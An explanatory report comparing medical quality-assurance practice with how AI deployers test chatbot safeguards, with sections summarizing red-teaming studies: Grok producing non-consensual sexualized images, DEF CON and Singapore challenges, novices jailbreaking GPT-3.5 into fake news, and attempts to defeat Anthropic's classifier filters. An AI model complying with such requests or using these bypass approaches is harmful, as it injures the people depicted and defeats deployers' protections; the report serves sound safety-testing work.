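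Laboratories also face an outside check called proficiency testing. For many common tests, they must enroll in an approved program that sends them samples, typically five at a time, three times a year. The staff do not know the correct values and must test the samples as they would patients' samples. The program grades the results. A laboratory that keeps failing may have to stop offering the test, and one that sends the samples to another laboratory can lose its certificate. Outside samples and grading make it harder for a laboratory to pass by choosing easy samples or judging its own results generously.

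### Software in device factories

The FDA's software assurance guidance of February 2026 applies to medical device makers as users of software. It covers the software, including AI tools, that they use in production and quality management, much of which they buy from others. It doesn't cover software inside the devices, and its recommendations are not binding.

A device company begins by asking what would happen if a function failed. The FDA considers the risk high if a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. For example, a program might order materials and deliver them to the production line. The risk is high if the program also checks the materials, but not if a qualified person checks them before use, because that person should catch any mix-up.

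The risk then guides the choice between scripted testing, in which the company records the test cases in advance, and unscripted testing. For high-risk functions, the FDA suggests scripted tests or a mixture of the two. For other functions, unscripted tests may be enough. This is not a strict rule, since unscripted testing sometimes suits a high-risk function better, and automated scripts can be an efficient way to test a low-risk one. The FDA's worked examples include these four functions:

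| Function | Effect of a failure | Testing by the device company |
|---|---|---|
| Help menu in a data-analysis program | Unlikely to affect safety | None |
| Reports that staff use only for review | Incomplete reports, but no foreseeable harm | None, because the supplier has validated the function |
| Opening a record when a product is faulty | A delay, while other procedures keep the product from leaving the factory | Exploratory testing against broad objectives |
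| Asking whether the company must correct or remove a faulty product already sold | A necessary correction or removal does not begin | Detailed scripted tests, repeated in various scenarios |

In all four cases, the company also assesses the supplier and checks the software's capabilities and installation. For the first two functions, the FDA considers this enough. The same program can need different testing for different uses. A company that uses an ordinary spreadsheet to record a curing process's temperature may be able to rely on the supplier's testing, but if it adds its own formulas to monitor the process, it may have to validate them itself.

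The FDA recognizes that a device company may have little access to a supplier's information and may be unable to audit the supplier on site. It suggests looking at other evidence, such as certifications, SOC reports and documents on how the supplier develops and tests its software. An AI deployer can get similar documents, but under the FDA's guidance they would be only a starting point for a high-risk function.

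Unscripted testing in the FDA's sense also includes a written record of what the company tested, what went wrong, whether the software is acceptable, who did the testing and when. In one example, a tester accidentally types text into a spreadsheet field meant for numbers and immediately sees an error. The company adds a rule that allows only numbers, the tester repeats the test, and the company records both the fault and the repair.

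A toy company could apply the same reasoning to a talking bear. It might test the volume control informally but should script its tests of what the bear says about knives, because nobody checks the bear's replies before a child hears them.

### What radiotherapy checks miss

Intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT) varies the strength of the radiation beam to give a tumor a high dose while sparing the tissue around it. Planning software calculates the dose for each patient, and the hospital typically checks the plan before treatment begins. Staff often do this by delivering the plan to a measuring device instead of the patient and comparing the readings with the dose the software calculated.

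Hospitals that take part in certain clinical trials also have to pass an outside test. The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), an American quality-assurance organization, sends them a phantom, a model of part of the body with radiation detectors inside. The hospital scans the phantom, plans a treatment, delivers it and returns the phantom to IROC for analysis. According to *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials*, hospitals irradiated 1,139 head-and-neck phantoms between 2001 and 2011, and 82% of the irradiations passed. The pass rate rose from about 69% to 91% over the period. The criteria were fairly generous, allowing errors of up to 7% in dose and 4 millimeters in position. With a 5% limit on dose error, only 69% would have passed.

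Researchers compared the two kinds of test on 855 irradiations of head-and-neck phantoms between 2003 and 2013, looking at whether each hospital's own check had predicted IROC's result. The hospitals' checks had flagged only 2% to 18% of the deliveries that failed IROC's test, depending on how the researchers interpreted the checks. This share, called sensitivity, ranged from 3% to 54% for different methods of checking. For the devices studied, no pass mark gave both good sensitivity and good specificity, which is the share of sound plans that a check correctly accepts. The researchers concluded that the local check was not a reasonable replacement for the phantom.

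In a later comparison, IROC recalculated the dose from each hospital's plan using separate software. An analysis presented in 2018 covered 337 irradiations, 18 of which had failed. The hospitals' own measurements had flagged one of the 18 (6%), while the recalculation flagged 13 (72%), though it also wrongly flagged more sound plans. *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (Kry et al., 2019) likewise found recalculation 12 times as sensitive, using 339 irradiations. Neither method was good at detecting more modest errors. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were so few failures, but a difference of one against 13 is unlikely to be due to chance.

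Many of the failures seem to begin in the planning software. According to *Survey results of 3D‐CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice*, calculation errors affected 68% of failing phantoms and 17% of passing ones. *Photon beam modeling variations predict errors in IMRT dosimetry audits* found unusual settings in the planning software in 68% of failing irradiations, compared with 42% of those that went well.

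A local measurement can miss such errors because staff first use the planning software to recalculate the patient's plan for the measuring device. This recalculation leaves out the patient's body, so the check cannot detect a mistake in how the software represents the body's density. The check can also miss small errors in the software's model of the beam if the detectors are too coarse or the tolerances too wide.

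In *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation*, Wegener, Abu Rashed and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of checking radiotherapy plans, measurement and recalculation, by planting 30 errors in plans at a German hospital. Measurement missed seven of the errors and recalculation missed four, and each wrongly flagged nine of 30 sound plans. Recalculation caught all the density errors, which measurement was especially likely to miss. Wegener and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, partly because recalculation cannot detect a fault in the treatment machine.

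Measurement did much better in this experiment than in the phantom audits, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers set the pass marks to separate these particular plans as well as possible, and half of the planted errors changed the dose to the target by more than 5%. On seven new faulty plans, measurement missed three errors and recalculation missed one.

Companies that deploy AI could also plant faults to find out how good their tests are. The Lagos pharmacy chain could switch off its chatbot's filter in a private copy and run its dangerous questions again. If the score stayed the same, the chain would know that it could not use these questions to check whether the filter was working.

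Without such an experiment or an outside test, a user may have no way to interpret a long run of good results. *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation* notes that traditional measurements may not be sensitive enough to detect many kinds of failure, including errors in dose calculation or plan transfer. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 checks and finds no serious error. The plans may all have been sound, but if ten were faulty, checks that catch 5% of faulty plans would still have about a 60% chance of missing all ten.

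The phantom test is not a perfect standard either. It covers the whole process, from scan to delivery, so a local check may miss some failures because it covers less. But some evidence suggests that the phantoms themselves can be trusted. In *IROC phantoms accurately detect MLC delivery errors*, Edward, Pollard-Larkin and colleagues introduced errors into the positions of the metal leaves that shape the beam, including random shifts of up to two millimeters, and concluded that the phantoms detected these errors accurately.

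Sun Nuclear's *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT QA* (2021) disputes the view that recalculation is more sensitive than measurement. Sun Nuclear makes the measuring device that Wegener and colleagues used, so it has a commercial interest in the question. *Improvements in treatment planning calculations motivated by tightening IMRT QA tolerances* (Stambaugh, Gagneur and colleagues, 2018) is a better defense of local checks. The team applied stricter criteria to 133 plans over two months and found far more marginal or failing results than they had predicted, which led them to investigate their calculations and make several improvements. The stricter criteria were useful there because the staff looked for the cause of the failures instead of relaxing the criteria again.

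Results can also differ between uses of the same technology. *Trends and Challenges* reviews IROC's audits of proton therapy, another form of radiotherapy, from 2009 to 2024. Institutions passed 97% of tests with a brain phantom but 57% with a liver phantom. A good result for one use is therefore weak evidence about another. Similarly, an AI model may refuse dangerous requests in English but not in Yoruba.

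### How many hospitals test AI locally

Hospitals have good reason to test AI on their own patients. Researchers found that models for predicting deaths in intensive care did not transfer reliably from the hospital or region where they were developed to others. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) argues that hospitals should test models locally and repeatedly instead of relying on a test with data from elsewhere.

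Nong and colleagues published the best-known figures on local testing in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. They used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy with their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. A model can pass an accuracy test and still fail a bias test if it is accurate on average but does badly for a small group of patients.

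Federal researchers have since analyzed the same survey and the one for 2024. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, separate hospitals that evaluated at least a few of their models from those that evaluated all or most:

| Hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
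| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Nong and colleagues' figures are close to the shares of hospitals that tested all or most of their models in 2023, so the remaining hospitals may have tested some of theirs. The surveys also relied on one person at each hospital to report its practices. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had evaluated them for bias. The figures do not measure how good the tests were, and given the radiotherapy results, a hospital that tests its models will not necessarily find their faults.

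Hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to test them, probably because the two jobs need similar skills. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger groups also tested more. This complicates the case for testing by deployers, because the hospitals that depended most on the maker were less likely to test its models. Possible reasons for not testing include cost, a lack of technical staff and a belief that testing is not required, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

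The same article gives an example of what local staff can find. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, examined a scheduling tool that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that the clinic could double-book those slots. If both patients turned up, each would get less time with the clinician. The tool based its predictions on characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The clinicians saw that double-booking could harm some groups of patients, and the health system chose instead to offer likely absentees flexible hours, video appointments and help with transport.

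UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (August 2026) reports a much higher figure for testing, with 92% of surveyed organizations saying they evaluate AI tools from outside companies before using them. But the survey covered only a little over two dozen health system leaders, and their methods ranged from formal protocols to limited pilots and informal approaches. Only 44% had a dedicated platform or environment for testing AI. UPMC, a large health system in Pittsburgh, ran the survey with KLAS Research and has built its own testing platform, Ahavi, so it has an interest in drawing attention to how many organizations lack one.

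Hospitals are adopting generative AI quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024, and that 32% had a chatbot for patients. About half of the hospitals using AI said they had developed some of it themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means modifying commercial models, for example by writing instructions for them. A laboratory that modifies a blood test has to establish the test's performance afresh. The federal figures on local testing do not cover generative AI, so they don't show how many hospitals do anything similar for a chatbot.

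### The Joint Commission guidance

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance on how hospitals should divide testing with makers. They advise a hospital to ask the maker how it tested the tool for its intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will validate or adjust the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. They also advise the hospital to check the tool for bias on local data, either alone or with the maker, before using it.

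Monitoring continues after launch, and its frequency depends on the risk. Hospitals should first ask how close the tool is to patient care decisions. A tool that informs treatment needs more frequent checks than one that helps with paperwork. The contract should settle who does the monitoring, since a small hospital may need the maker's help.

The guidance also recommends that hospitals report AI-related safety incidents confidentially to an independent organization, which can look for patterns and share the lessons without naming the hospital. A single hospital may see a rare fault only once and dismiss it as a fluke. In August 2026, the patient-safety organization ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

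In 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the guidance. Hackensack Meridian Health was the first health system to earn it, according to an August report (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the program assesses an organization's governance and does not certify individual AI products. In this respect it resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

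Radiology will soon have its own program. In December 2026, the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation program that will examine how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI. It will begin with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Neither program is yet equivalent to IROC's phantom, which tests the result of a hospital's work as well as its procedures.

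### Where the comparison with AI fails

Laboratories can verify a test because its maker has specified how it should perform. A cholesterol test has stated limits of error, and staff can buy samples with known values. Makers of general-purpose AI models rarely state how often a model will give dangerous advice to a pharmacy's customers, and there is no standard sample of those customers' questions. When the maker of a laboratory test provides no figures, the regulation requires the laboratory to establish the test's performance itself. A similar rule for AI would put the most work on deployers, many of which have far less expertise than a medical laboratory.

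Medical equipment also changes more slowly than AI models. A laboratory can verify a machine when it arrives and use it for years, running routine control samples to check whether its results have drifted. An AI model may be replaced by its maker within months. The Joint Commission and CHAI want makers to tell hospitals about updates, because an update may call for an unplanned check. The FDA has not settled how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. In October 2026 the American Hospital Association was still sending the agency recommendations on potential frameworks, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

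Finally, nobody designs blood samples to fool the machine that analyzes them, so samples with known values remain useful until they degrade. But a set of known attacks on an AI model can lose much of its value as a test once the maker has trained the model to resist them, because attackers will look for new ones. Medical methods are therefore a better guide to testing a safeguard in ordinary use, such as when a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot about painkillers, than to testing it against deliberate attacks.

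## What non-expert testers find and what they miss

Unlike a medical laboratory, which has trained staff to check its equipment, a toy company or pharmacy chain may have only ordinary employees to test a chatbot. The closest evidence of how well those employees would do comes from crowdworkers, journalists, convention visitors and volunteers who tried to make AI systems misbehave. They readily found failures that a plain request could trigger, but their results varied widely once a safeguard refused the first attempt.

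A non-expert here is someone with little or no experience attacking AI systems. Most pharmacists and linguists are non-experts in this sense, but they may recognize a bad answer that a security specialist would accept.

### Failures that appear after a plain request

In January 2026, the social media company X announced limits on the public output of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had been producing large numbers of sexualized images. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports on tests that nine of the agency's reporters ran after the announcement. They asked Grok to alter photos of people, including fully clothed colleagues and friends, to make the images sexually provocative or humiliating. In some requests, they told Grok that the person had not consented. They counted a failure whenever Grok produced a sexualized image.

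The reporters made 98 requests in two rounds. Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 (82%), according to TechStory. In 31 of those cases the reporters had described the person as especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the image would be used to degrade the person. In the second round Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%), according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance. According to dev.ua, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused similar requests, so not every AI system would have complied.

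Anyone could have made these requests and seen that the results were unacceptable, but a tester who checked only Grok's public account on X might have concluded that the new limits worked. Reporters found that the public account had largely improved, while the separate chatbot still complied, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organized a larger test of ordinary use in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Fifty-four specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries, had half a day to look for cultural stereotypes in four models' replies. They were told to write as well-meaning users would. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of their 2,209 submissions (60%), according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation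 Report* (2025). In 86% of the accepted cases, the tester needed only one message to elicit a stereotype.

IMDA then opened the challenge online for 12 days. The 308 people who took part each made far fewer submissions than the specialists, but annotators accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 submissions (61%), almost the same share. The volunteers were therefore about as good as the specialists at telling when they had found a stereotype.

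Humane Intelligence had also helped to run a public challenge at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in 2023. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried 21 tasks on eight chatbots. They submitted a conversation for grading when they believed they had completed a task. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organizers' initial data, lists 2,702 accepted submissions out of 6,384, or 42%. ITPro Today gives success rates for some of the tasks from the organizers' later report:

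| What the contestants tried to make the chatbot do | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 61% |
| Give false information about the law | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently through overcorrection | 40% |
| Say that one group of people is less valuable than another | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

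Contestants did best when they only had to get the chatbot to say something false, and worst when they had to get it to say something plainly offensive. One well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts. False answers do not require an attacker. In a summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organizers warn that innocent users can accidentally lead a chatbot to tell them what they want to hear. Pharmacists asking everyday questions would have a good chance of seeing this.

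These rates are weak evidence about any one product today. The eight chatbots all date from 2023, and some were research models with little safety training, while others had extra layers of protection. A single accepted conversation also does not show how often a fault occurs. The 2024 DEF CON event moved away from collecting one-off failures and had participants practice reporting flaws in a single model, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024).

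### When the chatbot refuses the first request

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, compared novices with more knowledgeable testers. They asked 92 adults who had used ChatGPT before to get OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. Half had rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10, and the researchers classed them as novices and the rest as experts. Everyone could try as often as they liked and stop at any time. The researchers scored the answers for detail and gave refusals a zero.

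Fifty of the participants, 39 of them novices, simply asked for the story, and all of these requests failed. A company whose staff had stopped there would have concluded that the safeguard worked. Yet participants in both groups often got past it with further attempts. The experts generally got more detailed answers and succeeded more often, while some novices never succeeded. Half the participants could use ChatGPT to help them plan, but this made no statistically significant difference.

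The novices tried more varied attacks than the experts, who tended to imitate attacks they already knew. The novices also came up with a kind of attack that the researchers had not found among 448 collected online. This is a reason to include a few novices in a test even when experts are available. The comparison is limited because it used one request and one model, which is now old, and the participants rated their own expertise.

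Skill also varies greatly among non-experts. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports on 324 American crowdworkers who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to behave badly. Most conversations lasted no more than four exchanges, and workers could finish ten or more in an hour. Workers rated the success of each attempt from 0 to 4 when it ended, and by these ratings they succeeded about 35% of the time.

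About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, but the most active workers were not necessarily the most effective. Ganguli and colleagues estimated ability separately, using an automated score for how harmful the assistant's replies were, and found that some workers were particularly effective. Some people, paid by the task, rushed through many nearly identical attempts with little thought about whether they were useful.

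Capture-the-flag contests give a clearer picture of what testers miss, because the organizers build a weakness into each system and players try to find it. IMDA held one in January 2026 for more than 80 people from 14 countries, with backgrounds ranging from cybersecurity to linguistics. After a training session, they had three hours to make each of seven simulated apps leak hidden text, first in English and then in a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) says everyone solved at least one task in each language, but only six people solved them all. Lack of time may partly explain why so few finished, since players had only about 13 minutes for each of the 14 tasks.

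A contest run by the security company HackerOne had a similar spread, with roughly a third of players solving everything and many solving very little. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports that about 98% of active players completed the introductory task, but only 34% completed the last and most complicated one. These players had chosen to enter a hacking contest, so a random group of office workers would probably do worse.

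A company that wants its staff to test a chatbot could hold a short contest to find the best testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 public exercise that selected testers this way. It was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. One task was to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. The organizers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise on office software. Kennedy and colleagues argue that such public exercises could also help small companies that cannot afford a red team.

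### Recognizing a bad answer

Testers can produce a failure without noticing it, or report one that others would not count. At DEF CON, graders rejected 58% of the conversations that contestants submitted as successes. Anthropic had three reviewers reassess 1,000 of the crowdworkers' conversations. Agreement between the original worker and the reviewers, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no.

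Part of the disagreement probably arose because Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined. IMDA trained its annotators for the Singapore challenge on stereotypes with a written guide that covered borderline cases. A deployer could do the same at little cost.

A guide cannot replace knowledge of the subject. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for dangerous technical instructions, but the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell if the answers would work. A shop assistant may not notice that a chatbot has recommended twice the safe dose of a painkiller. A pharmacist with no experience of AI would be much better at finding this kind of fault.

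### Experienced testers against a stronger safeguard

Anthropic's trial of its Constitutional Classifier filters, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), shows how hard a strong safeguard can be to defeat. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, considering their experience and availability. Most of the evidence comes from 183 active participants, who ranged from professional testers to newcomers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for an attack that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

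The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six, but none answered more than five when Anthropic required the full level of detail. Sharma and colleagues also think many of the higher-scoring answers would have been less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

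More than 30 reports contained a successful answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. A company that tested its safeguard with a single forbidden question could therefore badly misjudge it. Yu and colleagues also used only one request, which limits what their results can show about novices.

One report at first appeared to show a complete bypass of the filters. Anthropic's investigation found that the filters had correctly flagged the answers, but an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens, perhaps 100 words, after the flag. Outside testers exposed the fault, but finding its cause required access to the system.

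The filters would also have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude website, far too much for a pharmacy's customers. A later version, designed to block information on chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It stopped more than 95% of attacks in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. These figures are encouraging, but they don't show how well the later version would withstand thousands of hours of attempts by people.

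Later tests of comparable safeguards have had mixed results. FAR.AI failed to break the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, but the AI Security Institute repeatedly broke those on GPT-5.6. The safeguards and subjects differed, and the institute had inside access that the participants in Anthropic's trial lacked, so the results do not show how much of the institute's success came from skill.

In a month-long public contest that the security company Gray Swan (2025) held with the institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out harmful actions. Only about 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, but with so many attempts, participants broke every model many times and succeeded with all 44 kinds of harmful behavior. An employee who made 20 attempts with the same success rate would expect fewer than one success, and would probably be less skilled than many of the contestants,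 who were competing for $171,800 in prizes.

### How instructions affect the result

A deployer can choose how to instruct its testers as well as whom to use. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 using people and 190 automated. It found that instructions differed in 13 ways, including their length, how precisely they named a risk and whether they defined harm. Two tests of the same system for the same danger could use instructions with almost nothing in common.

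The researchers then tested some of these differences in a simulation. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers, including Anthropic's 2022 study, and adapted them to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried each attack on five models, for 22,500 attempts. Technical failures left 20,812 usable results, and another AI model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

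| Instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

The attackers' success also depended on how precisely the instructions named the risk, but the effect varied by type of harm. For psychological harm, attackers did better with the broadest and the most specific instructions than with those in between. For physical harm, their success rate fell from 14.6% with the broadest instructions to 12.5% with the most specific. One plausible reason is that models have the strongest safeguards against the best-known dangers, so attackers told to pursue one of them get more refusals.

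All the attackers were AI models, so the study is only indirect evidence about human testers. Examples might give people ideas, or they might stop people from thinking of anything else. The findings on examples and definitions are also less certain than the rest, because each of the five original sets of instructions either had these features or lacked them, and other differences between the sets might explain the results. The main results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more advanced model as the attacker, and again with that model as the target.

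Results from human testers give some support to Feffer and colleagues' broader conclusion that a test cannot rule out harms nobody was told to look for. Anthropic's crowdworkers received a short list of example topics and otherwise relied on their creativity. In nearly 39,000 attempts, the researchers saw none that asked the assistant to write harmful computer code, although the assistant's training data had included code. Anthropic's staff also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' results. A deployer whose product can do something unusual, such as place orders or send messages, should therefore tell its testers about that ability.

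### Harms that local people know to look for

There is a case for lay testers even if they are not good attackers. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026), an independent researcher in Bengaluru, accepts that automated methods search a given list of harms faster and more cheaply than people do, but argues that these methods cannot detect that the list is incomplete. The developers who write these lists mostly work in English and have Western law and institutions in mind, so people who live where a product is used are more likely to think of what is missing.

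One of Gaikwad's examples is the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated the devices mostly on people with light skin. Years later, researchers found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More measurements on the original group would not have revealed the problem.

Gaikwad's own experiment supports only part of the argument. Gaikwad gave a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 75 harmful requests from a standard English test, in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 unsafe answers to the 375 translated requests (9.3%), which agrees with Anyanwu and colleagues' results in Yoruba. The experiment does not show that local people find new kinds of harm, because every request came from the existing list, software translated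 the requests, and an AI model judged the answers. A fairer test would compare local people with an automated attacker and count the local harms each found.

The Singapore exercises come closer, though they did not make that comparison either. Before the 2024 challenge, the specialists chose the biases that mattered most in their own countries. The Indian group added caste, which was not among the nine general categories in IMDA's list. Tests designed elsewhere could also include caste, but only after someone who knew it mattered had suggested it. This is good evidence that local knowledge can improve a test, but it does not show how often that knowledge uncovers something developers would have missed.

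The evidence is stronger that local testers find failures in their own languages. Regional languages accounted for 69% of the accepted submissions from the specialists in 2024, although IMDA notes that the testers' fluency affected this share. In the 2026 contest, IMDA grouped attacks into four kinds, and three of them succeeded more often in the regional languages than in English. Success rates ranged from 26% to 59% in the regional languages and from 22% to 48% in English. Vietnamese testers completed the easy tasks within half an hour, but their approach did not work as well on apps in other languages, such as Malay. A company that sells in Vietnam and Malaysia would therefore need testers in both Vietnamese and Malay.

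### Which failures ordinary staff are likely to find

The table applies this evidence to employees with no special training who can use the finished product but cannot inspect it. "Measured" means that people in at least one of these studies found such failures, whether or not they were company employees. "Inferred" means that the judgment goes beyond what the studies tested.

| Kind of failure | What ordinary staff are likely to find | Basis |
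|---|---|---|
| The safeguard is absent or switched off | Most cases, if they ask about the right subject | Inferred from the success of plain requests |
| The safeguard covers only part of the product | The failure, if they try every part, but often not its cause | Measured for Grok; the difficulty of finding the cause is inferred from one case at Anthropic |
| The safeguard fails in ordinary use | Frequent failures that they have the knowledge to recognize | Measured at DEF CON and in Singapore |
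| The safeguard fails in a particular language | Many failures, if they speak the language well | Measured in Singapore |
| The safeguard fails in long conversations | Some failures, if they have enough time | Inferred, apart from the consumer group's tests of Kumma |
| The safeguard fails only against a skilled attacker | Few failures, and fewer as the safeguard gets stronger | The gap in skill is measured for GPT-3.5; its size for strong safeguards is inferred |
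| The safeguard blocks legitimate requests | Most common cases, if they use the product for normal tasks | Inferred |
| The provider's monitoring misses misuse | Almost nothing, because the replies need not show whether the monitor noticed | Inferred |

The judgment about long conversations is among the least certain because most of these exercises hardly tested them. Conversations at DEF CON averaged 9.4 messages, including the chatbot's replies, and the scoring in Singapore encouraged people to succeed with one message. An employee who tests in either way would be unlikely to discover what a product such as a talking toy bear says after an hour of conversation.

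People who are trying to break a safeguard have no reason to report that it is too strict, so they can easily overlook excessive blocking even though it is easy to recognize. The nearest task at DEF CON, on overcorrection, attracted 191 of 17,469 conversations, the fewest of any task. Anthropic's discovery that its filters would refuse 44% of ordinary traffic came from measuring their effect on that traffic, not from the attackers' reports. A deployer can test for excessive blocking by giving some staff a list of normal jobs to do with the product and no instructions to attack it.

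## How much a clean test result proves

Even a tester who recognizes every bad answer will miss a failure that doesn't occur during the test. A small test without failures is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Let p be the failure rate, the share of inputs on which a safeguard fails, and let n be the number of tests. If the tests are independent, each has a 1 − p chance of going well, and the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

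1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate | 30 tests | 500 tests | 3,000 tests | 30,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 39% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 5% | 26% | 95% |

Thirty prompts, which one employee could type in an afternoon, will almost always reveal a failure that occurs on average once in 10 prompts, but will miss a 1-in-100 failure about three times out of four. Even 500 prompts have only a 5% chance of revealing a 1-in-10,000 failure. Yet over a million conversations, with one chance of failure in each, that failure will occur about 100 times.

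Failures this rare are realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave prohibited replies to ChatGPT users. Per 100,000 replies, it found 110.2 with prohibited sexual content, 13.7 with prohibited violence and 3.7 with unsafe help with self-harm. A company that tried 500 typical ChatGPT prompts would have had about a 7% chance of seeing at least one reply with prohibited violence.

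### The rule of three

A company that has seen no failures can use the same formula to ask how high the failure rate might still be. The usual method is to find the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use the rule for complications none of their patients had yet had, provided there were more than 30 patients. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

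The bound is 10% after 30 clean tests and 0.6% after 500. If the Lagos pharmacy chain's chatbot answered all 200 dangerous questions in English safely, it might still give dangerous advice on up to 1.5% of such questions. The rule gives only an upper bound, so the true rate could be much lower, even zero. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the chain would need 30,000 clean tests.

### Failures that testers miss

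*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that medical reviewers who read that a treatment had no adverse effects should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied. The same applies to AI testing. If testers recognize only a share s of the failures they see, the chance of catching at least one in n tests falls to 1 − (1 − sp)^n, and the upper bound on the failure rate p after a clean result rises to 3/(sn).

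At a sensitivity of 50%, 500 tests provide only as much evidence as 250 tests with perfect sensitivity. The chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 failure falls from 39% to 22%, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result doubles to 1.2%. Sensitivity can be far lower. Hospitals' own radiotherapy checks flagged 2% to 18% of the deliveries that failed an outside test. At 5% sensitivity, 500 tests would be equivalent to 25, and the bound would be 12%.

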